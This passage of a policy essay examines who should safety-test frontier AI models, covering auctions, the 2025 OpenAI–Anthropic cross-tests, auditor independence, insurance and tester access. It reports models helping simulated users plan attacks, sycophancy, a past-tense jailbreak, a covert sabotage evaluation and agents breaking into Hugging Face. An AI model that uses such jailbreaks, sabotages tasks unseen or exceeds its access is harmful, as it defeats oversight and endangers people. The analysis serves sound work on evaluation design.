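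A developer choosing who tests its model will compare these totals correctly only if it expects to bear the whole of *H*. Kierans and colleagues describe how American law has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957, and point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do. Bankruptcy similarly limits what a company without a legal cap would pay. Suppose a miss would cost society 100 but the developer at most 8. For the developer, the totals are then 2.6 for its own test, 2.8 for the rival's and 3.4 for the standing body's, so it tests its own model. For society, the same totals are 21, 12 and 8, so the developer's choice is the worst of the three. This is a serious problem for applying Calabresi and Hirschoff's test to catastrophic risks, since the party best placed to weigh the costs may be weighing only its own share of them.

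### Getting honest prices from testers

To assign tests by cost, a regulator would have to learn the costs from the parties. If testing is an unpaid duty, every party has a reason to exaggerate its costs. The rival in the example could claim that a test costs it 4 instead of 2, and the test would go to another party. Reimbursing claimed costs doesn't help, because a tester would then profit from exaggerating.

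A second-price auction, a type the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes this incentive. Each party submits a sealed bid for doing the task. The lowest bidder gets the task and is paid the second-lowest bid. If the parties in the example bid their true costs of 1, 2 and 3, the developer wins and receives 2.

The rival gains nothing by misstating its cost. Suppose its true cost is 2 but it bids 2.8. This changes the outcome only if the lowest competing bid is between 2 and 2.8. If the competing bid is under 2, the rival loses whether it bids 2 or 2.8. If the competing bid is over 2.8, the rival wins either way and gets the same payment, because the competing bid sets the payment. But if the competing bid is 2.5, the rival loses a task that would have paid 2.5 for work costing 2. Bidding 1.5 changes the outcome only if the lowest competing bid is between 1.5 and 2, and then the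 rival wins a task that pays less than it costs.

The auction finds the cheapest test but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. In the example it selects the developer, which misses 20% of hazards and is the worst choice at *H* = 100. The regulator could instead rank bidders by price plus the expected cost of the hazards they miss. The standing body would then win with a total of 8, against 12 for the rival and 21 for the developer. It would be paid 7, the price that brings its total up to the runner-up's 12.

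But every bidder then has a reason to exaggerate its accuracy, which is harder to check than a price because a missed hazard may not come to light for years. The regulator could plant known flaws in practice models and count how many each bidder finds, although a tester that is good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding natural ones. The regulator would also have to make sure the winner puts the same effort into the real test.

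Bids in an auction would also reflect what each party stands to gain from the job, as well as what the work costs. A developer might offer to test its own model for nothing, because a lenient test would bring forward a profitable launch. A rival might bid very low to get an early look at a competitor's model. The job would then tend to go to the party with the largest conflict of interest. Also, only a handful of companies could test a frontier model well, and auctions work badly with few bidders because they can agree on their bids in advance.

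### The 2025 cross-tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests, which look for harmful or unintended behaviour, on models the other had already released. Both worked through the other's API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. They published their results on the same day in August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a report with almost the same title (OpenAI, 2025).

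Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A version of Claude played users and invented situations for the models, starting from 250 prompts. A second Claude model then scored the transcripts of about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". They judged that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they often helped simulated users with tasks such as planning terrorist attacks or making drugs, in many cases after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which in the worst cases meant encouraging a user's apparent delusions.

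When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models were good at following a developer's instructions even when a user tried to override them. On questions meant to expose made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. They scored lower than o3 and o4-mini on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model. One jailbreak that worked was to put a harmful request in the past tense, as if it were a question about history.

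The exercise also showed how a skilled tester can underestimate an unfamiliar model's abilities. Anthropic had built its testing software around Claude, and in the main tests OpenAI's models had to call tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues thought the set-up almost certainly caused them. They also left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their software. In a separate test of whether models could sabotage a task without being noticed, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own infrastructure, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A regulator that relied on those scores might have overestimated the safety of OpenAI's models.

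OpenAI's tests had a related weakness. Many of the prompts came from people attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them against Claude, which may have had different weak points. The automatic grader also marked some polite, indirect refusals as failures, more often for Claude. After checking a large sample by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini in one of the jailbreak tests.

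The exercise offers mixed evidence on least-cost assignment. The companies exchanged useful information, and Anthropic said that the work exposed ways to improve its own tests. But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that Anthropic mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, while Anthropic said that direct coordination takes substantial logistical work and should remain a small part of its testing. Anthropic suggested that publishing test materials for others to use would be easier to scale up. Neither company tried to measure miss rates, so the results can't be used to fill in the numbers in the worked comparison.

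### Attempts to repeat the exercise

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted such exchanges to happen more regularly, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. A year later, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a second round. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), a legally binding contract would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and neither could have kept the data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the talks took place earlier in 2026 and that the draft excluded unreleased models. Even if signed, the contract would therefore not have provided for tests before release.

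Reports differ on what happened next. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* both described the talks as continuing. But the original headline said that the companies "neared" a deal, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says that they abandoned it at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan relies on a podcast's summary, so the evidence that the deal collapsed is weak, but there is no public sign of a second exchange.

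Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in July 2026, in which leading AI companies would review one another's most advanced models before release and the government would step in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies as participants. He acknowledged that xAI's rivals had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

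Musk mainly argues that developers stop noticing their own mistakes, much as writers do when they proofread their own books. A developer may also train a model until it passes familiar tests without making it any safer, and a rival's unfamiliar tests could reveal this. These are good reasons to want a second tester, but the proposal falls far short of giving each test to the party that can do it at least cost. If eight or nine companies all tested one another, each new generation of models would need 56 to 72 separate exchanges. Specialist testing would need far fewer, because one company would handle each kind of hazard.

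### Trade secrets

A rival that tests a company's model learns what the model does well and where its safeguards fail. Ehsan argues that the company is harmed immediately, while the safety benefit is spread across society, so its lawyers may advise against a deal that its researchers want. A rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about attempts to distil their models. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic also accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

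According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, Musk replies that companies could inspect the logs of each test, since a tester that tried to copy a model would leave a record. This would probably catch large-scale distillation, which needs many queries, but it would not stop the tester's staff from remembering a clever technique. The risk is also greater before release. A rival gains little from testing a released model, because any customer can already question it, whereas an unreleased model reveals what its developer is about to sell. Secrecy is therefore the biggest obstacle at the stage when a safety test would be most useful.

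Developers worry about leaks even when the tester is not a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 about evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies feared that the evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and one proposed safeguard would bar anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time, a condition that a rival's employees could never meet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to resources such as source code and training data. The draft contract with Anthropic offered only API access. If a test needs deep access, a neutral tester may therefore be a better choice than a more skilled rival, because the developer has less to lose by letting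 it in.

Alternatively, the rival could give its test to a neutral body, which would run it without showing the rival the model or showing the developer the questions. This would protect both sides' secrets, but the neutral body would need enough skill to run a test it did not build. If it did this regularly, it could spread the cost of that skill over many tests.

### Competition law

Competing companies that cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. The suit concerns the pace of development and is not evidence that safety testing is illegal.

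Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former officials who doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. The article suggests a 2014 policy statement as a model. It lets companies share technical information about cyber threats as long as they avoid matters such as prices, output and strategic plans. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has also said the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

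These assurances do not grant immunity. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis mainly of agreements to slow down, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that the existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection. Lawmakers have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems, but it might not cover every kind of test.

The safest design separates the duty to run a test from the decision on release. Having a rival report flaws while the developer alone decides what to do about them looks like ordinary technical cooperation, but letting the rival block the launch looks more like competitors controlling one another's output. Smaller companies might also suffer if the largest developers certified one another and customers came to expect a certificate. Ehsan warns that this could raise barriers to entry without improving safety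 much.

### A rival's reasons to find fault

A company gains when a competitor's launch is delayed, so it has a motive to exaggerate the problems it finds in that competitor's model. The 2025 exercise is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. The transcripts that a Claude model scored also didn't show which model was being tested, except in rare cases where the model identified itself. But the stakes were low, since the models were already on sale and the companies exchanged results before publishing them. A rival would have a much stronger motive to exaggerate if its test could delay a major launch.

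A rival's motive to find fault is also useful, because a company that wants to embarrass a competitor will search hard for real flaws. Others can usually check its findings by repeating the prompts or examining the transcript. The damage from a developer's bias towards passing its own model is harder to detect, because nobody can inspect a hazard that the tester never found. Testers paid by the company they examine may have a similar bias. False alarms still cost money even after someone corrects them, so a system that relied on rivals would need a quick and neutral way to settle disputes.

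Rivals could also be too lenient. Two companies that test each other may each go easy on the other's model in the hope of similar treatment, or one may keep quiet about a flaw that its own model shares. Assigning testers at random would weaken the first incentive, because two companies would rarely be testing each other's models. With only a few companies able to do the tests, though, each would soon be paired with the same companies again.

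Musk has said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. That liability would give warnings force, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid them. Ehsan argues that the first company to volunteer would create a written record of known risks that its competitors would not have, and that a rule binding everyone would remove this disadvantage. But if tests by rivals came to cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, a court might reason as one did about the tugboat's radio and hold a company responsible for refusing a test.

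## Independence: who chooses and pays the tester

Neither a rival developer nor a commercial auditor is a fully independent tester, because independence means freedom from influence by anyone with a stake in the result. That influence can take several forms. A rival does not need its competitor's money, but it may exaggerate the flaws in the competitor's model. A commercial auditor, which gains nothing from a failed launch, may instead understate the flaws so that the developer renews its contract.

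### The parts of independence

The table compares METR, CAISI and the consulting firm Accenture on six aspects of independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

| Question | METR | Accenture at Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | The developer, by granting access | Anthropic | The developer, by signing a voluntary agreement |
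| Who pays? | Donors, though developers supply some free computing | Anthropic | Taxpayers |
| Who can dismiss it? | The developer can refuse access next time | Anthropic, as the client | The developer can withdraw, and the administration can replace the director |
| Where do staff come from and go to? | Some have close ties to developers' staff | Accenture's own AI business | One director came from Anthropic and OpenAI |
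| Who controls publication? | METR publishes its own reports | Not settled | The administration |
| Does it compete with the developer? | No | No, but it is a business partner | No |

A tester can therefore refuse a company's money and still need its goodwill, as METR does. A rival developer would do well on payment but badly on the last question.

Who chooses the tester, who pays, and whether anyone rechecks the results all affect whether a tester gains by being lenient. Suppose leniency is worth *b* to the tester in future business, someone exposes a false result with probability *q*, and the tester loses *L* if exposed. The tester then gains from leniency whenever *b* > *qL*. If outsiders would expose one false result in five, *L* has to be more than 5*b* to deter leniency. If they would expose one in a hundred, it has to be more than 100*b*. Taking selection and payment away from the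 developer lowers *b*, and rechecking results raises *q*. Four economists tried both changes together in India.

### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's rules, which included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking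 all the readings.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
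4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

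In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen or paid it, so better auditors did not cause this improvement.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one on honesty because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group pushed up the estimate. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reduction in pollution was mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

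Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

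### How far the trial applies to AI

Gujarat's old system had licensing, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings. Plans for licensed verifiers of AI models rely on much the same safeguards. If the developer chooses and pays the verifier, a licence alone is unlikely to keep it honest.

The same firms became more truthful under better incentives, which is also encouraging. AI has few qualified testers, so a reform that worked only by replacing them would be hard to carry out.

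Other features of the trial are harder to copy. A college could take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the two readings, but there is no agreed correct measurement of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A regulator could have a second team repeat a random fifth of AI tests with more time and better tools. That would expose lazy or dishonest work, but it would not reveal a hazard that neither team thought to look for.

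Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all taking the same standard measurements. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, says there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide. They have different specialities, so a lottery might send a hacking expert to run a biology test. A regulator could draw lots within each speciality instead. It could also make assignments last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when learning about a client is expensive.

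The biggest difference is whether a bad result carries a penalty. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the pollution board could shut them down. The voluntary American scheme has no penalty for a bad result, so more honest testing might inform the public without changing what developers do.

### Rating agencies

A company that issues a bond usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. The company can approach several agencies and hire the most generous. Many people blame this practice for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis.

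Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

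Neither study was an experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. But they concern an industry much more like AI verification, with complex products, a few well-known assessors and large fees. The risk to their reputations did not make the agencies careful enough, although a famous agency should have more reason to be careful than an obscure pollution auditor.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. An issuer could then no longer withhold the fee over a low rating, but it could still hire a different agency next time. An AI developer that paid its verifier in advance could likewise switch to another verifier next time.

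### Insurance instead of hired verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) applies the comparison with rating agencies to licensed verifiers. Gabriel Weil is a law professor and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. Under the main American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay a government-licensed verifier. Weil expects verifiers to compete by being lenient, since a developer can hire whichever one is easiest to satisfy.

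Supporters of licensed verifiers also start from the conflict of interest. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and public companies do not approve their own accounts. These supporters expect the government to revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that catching lenient verifiers requires a public body with technical expertise and political independence, and that a government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

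A small expert body might be able to police a testing market that it could not replace, provided that developers no longer chose or paid their testers. In Gujarat, auditors became much more truthful even though the colleges rechecked only a fifth of the readings, but the plants under the new system had also stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expect rechecks alone to do little while a reputation for leniency helps an auditor to be rehired. The expert body would still need the skill to recognise a bad test, which takes more expertise for AI than for smoke measurements.

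Defenders of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and now charges their manufacturers for it. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers' fees do less to compromise its testing because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust. But an AI model that attacks a hospital's computers may harm people who never bought anything from its developer.

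Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk, perhaps by hiring the same specialists a verifier would, and would lose money if it underestimated a danger. It could charge a higher premium for a model that was hard to evaluate, or insure it only if the developer improved containment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurance has to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to insure against damages so large that it would go bankrupt before paying them.

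LawAI has also published the argument for insurers that a company insuring several AI developers might pay for a test that all of them could use. Fire insurance offers a comparison. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would.

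#### Can insurers price a rare catastrophe?

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. There is a 99% chance that it will go ten years without a claim. An insurer that ignored the danger would probably look as competent as a careful one, and it could charge less.

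Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect such risks. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that no plausible policy could cover the damages if an AI system killed a million people. The 2026 essay proposes several remedies for harms beyond the insurers' reach:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.
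- All leading developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident.
- The government would cover losses above a certain level, as it does for terrorism.
- Courts would award extra damages after near misses.

The last remedy depends on how common near misses are. To face the full expected harm, the developer would have to pay $1 billion per near miss if there were 1,000 for every $1 trillion catastrophe. If there were only ten, it would have to pay $100 billion for each, which could bankrupt it.

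Governments have already acted as the insurer of last resort for nuclear power and terrorism (Trout, 2024). This ensures that victims receive compensation, but it leaves private insurers with no reason to care about losses above the level where the government takes over. The government would have to judge those risks itself, and Weil's argument started from the premise that governments are poorly placed to do so.

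Weil's best answer is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. A developer that contains its agents to avoid an ordinary break-in also makes a disastrous one less likely. This argument is persuasive for hacking and models that act without permission, since both have already caused incidents short of catastrophe. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where most of the expected harm may come from a single catastrophe. An insurer would have little financial reason to pay for an expensive uplift study.

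The record of cyber insurance is also discouraging. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. AI insurers have a similar problem, since they often cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its controls exist. The paper is mainly about companies that use AI. A developer's insurer could refuse cover until it got access, but this would work only if the developer could not find a less demanding insurer.

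#### Who picks the insurer?

Under Weil's plan the developer would still choose its insurer, and would naturally look for a low premium and few conditions. For ordinary harms, this is less of a problem than letting a developer choose its own verifier, because a careless insurer would soon be paying claims. It is just as much of a problem for catastrophes, because neither company would ever pay the full cost of one, so the developer could pick an insurer that asked few questions about the risk.

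Nuclear insurance pools have existed since the 1950s, and a compulsory pool for AI would remove developers' choice of insurer. But it would also remove the competition that Weil relies on to produce accurate prices. On balance, compulsory insurance looks like a good way to pay for tests of common harms, but a poor substitute for publicly chosen testers where the harm could be catastrophic.

### The dispute over evaluation nonprofits

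METR and similar nonprofits seem to avoid the problem because developers do not pay for their verdicts, but critics say they still depend on the companies. One critic, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence argue that evaluators hesitate to criticise developers in public because they need developers' permission to see unreleased models. Evaluators and developers also share friends, career paths and assumptions, which may lead them to overlook the same dangers. The campaigners add that testing does little good unless a law forces companies to act on the results. Without such a law, they say, testing gives developers good publicity and leaves outsiders to prove that a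 model is dangerous.

NPR reports that METR acknowledged having an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR worked from a research centre that also hosted some developers' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

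The nonprofits' defenders have good replies to concerns about staff ties to AI developers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Financial regulators also recruit from banks, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Defenders would rather judge evaluators by their published work than by their connections.

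Evaluators sometimes publish information that is unwelcome to developers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had given it four working days with a new model, one fewer than agreed and far short of the 20 that a voluntary standard calls for. An evaluator afraid to criticise the developer would probably have omitted this. But readers cannot see what evaluators leave out, so a few frank disclosures are only modest evidence of independence.

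Another reply is that lawmakers find it easier to require outside tests once working methods and experienced testers exist. This is plausible, and bills now before legislatures rely on outside evaluators. But the campaigners could still be right that developers will use voluntary tests to argue against stricter rules. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators think the companies want to set the terms for their own safety protocols.

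The charge is most convincing about access to models and least convincing about money. METR can turn down a developer's payment, but it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. A legal right of access would remove the need for that consent, but more donations would not.

### How to pay evaluators

In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described a small field trying to grow very quickly. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry tasks, had grown from 8 to about 30 employees during the year and raised $40 million from investors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

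Donations avoid that problem only if the donors have no stake in the result. The funders of AVERI, a nonprofit that a former OpenAI policy chief founded to promote audits of AI companies, include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of leading developers, though no executives (Fortune, 2026). Such donors may sincerely want more scrutiny, but some may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. METR says it accepts no payment from developers or their employees.

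Anthropic chose the simplest method and is paying Accenture directly. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's budget. Anthropic says that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation.

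The arrangement also involves a conflict of interest, because Accenture helps Anthropic sell its Claude models to businesses, including banks and drug companies. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed this conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the precedent of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

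On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. According to AFP, they wrote that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A developer could still choose a firm that met all three, pay it a flat fee and decline to rehire it, so the conditions would not remove the incentive that distorted audits in Gujarat.

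Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to keep AI companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

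With five companies, the fund would receive $50 million to $250 million a year. The plan matches the Gujarat reform on selection and payment but has no random rechecks or bonus for accuracy. Adding the rechecks would be sensible, since an assessor paid by the fund can still do poor work or hope for a job at the company it assesses.

Contributions would also have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years. Otherwise a company that disliked the fund's assessors could threaten to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could set up the fund and provide the first money. This might be the quickest way to start, but it would give the companies a say in the fund's founding rules.

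Even a well-funded tester learns little if the developer's staff are afraid to talk to it. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public evidence does not show who is right, but either way the firings could make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

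### Independence from government

Public money protects a tester from developers but not from politicians. Collin Burns, the CAISI director who lost the post after four days, was a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its limits on using its models in autonomous weapons.

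The White House could defend Burns's removal as protecting the centre's independence, because an official who has just left a company may favour it even after selling the shares. But Burns had already given up equity, which is the usual remedy for a financial conflict, and the dispute gave the administration a reason to want someone less friendly to Anthropic. Whichever motive was stronger, later directors will know that they can lose the job within days, and that could influence how they report on a company the White House likes or dislikes.

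Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. The centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and works through voluntary agreements, so a developer that resents a test can stop supplying its models. This gives developers an opportunity to influence the evaluations, but Hatheway does not identify any finding that a company changed.

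CAISI is therefore exposed to pressure from both developers and the administration, and some remedies for one problem would worsen the other. If the White House excludes everyone who has worked at a leading developer, the centre will have fewer people who can challenge what developers tell it. Giving the director a fixed term would reduce political pressure without shrinking the pool of candidates. A legal duty to publish results, except for dangerous details, would help against both kinds of pressure, because neither a company nor an administration could quietly suppress an unwelcome finding.

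## What an outside tester needs to see and do

A tester with no financial or political ties can still learn very little, because the developer controls access to an unreleased model. This gives developers their strongest argument against outside testing. They know their models best, and an outsider who finds nothing wrong may have had too little access to find a problem.

### The argument from distance

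The argument has three premises: the developer knows the model best, nobody can find a well-hidden hazard without that knowledge, and outsiders cannot acquire it. If all three are true, a clean result from an outside tester is weak evidence of safety, and it does harm if the public mistakes it for strong evidence.

Developers know the most about how they trained a model. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, cites their teams' deep knowledge as a reason outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them. But the Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. A company with no weapons experts could know every detail of its model's training and still not notice that an answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

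A successful attack proves that a model can attack, whoever runs the test, so the tester's access matters most when the test finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, a tester with deep access would find it 90% of the time, and a tester with little access 30% of the time. When the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2% if the tester had deep access, but only to about 15% if the tester had little.

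On these numbers, the developer seems to be the better tester, but only if it reports everything it finds. If its team would spot the ability 90% of the time but dismiss half of those findings, a clean report would leave the chance at 12%, hardly lower than after the distant outsider's test.

The premise that outsiders cannot acquire the necessary knowledge is the weakest, because developers largely decide what outsiders see. Some useful checks also require little access. In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI that automates research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR could see this without knowing the models as well as Anthropic did.

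So the argument is a good reason to give outsiders more access rather than to do without them. Developers can still object that access takes up staff time and exposes trade secrets.

### What a sound test requires

Proper elicitation takes time, computing power and a version of the model without safeguards, and a tester who lacks any of these may judge a model safe only because the test was weak. Time also limits how much people can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

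A tester must also check that the safeguards work and that customers will get the version it tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing a model's instructions, filters and tools.

Internal records help prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The public model may be well controlled while staff use a riskier one that the auditor never saw. Or the company may protect its stored weights so poorly that thieves could take them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved. Test logs, incident reports and records of how the company used its computers make such gaps easier to notice.

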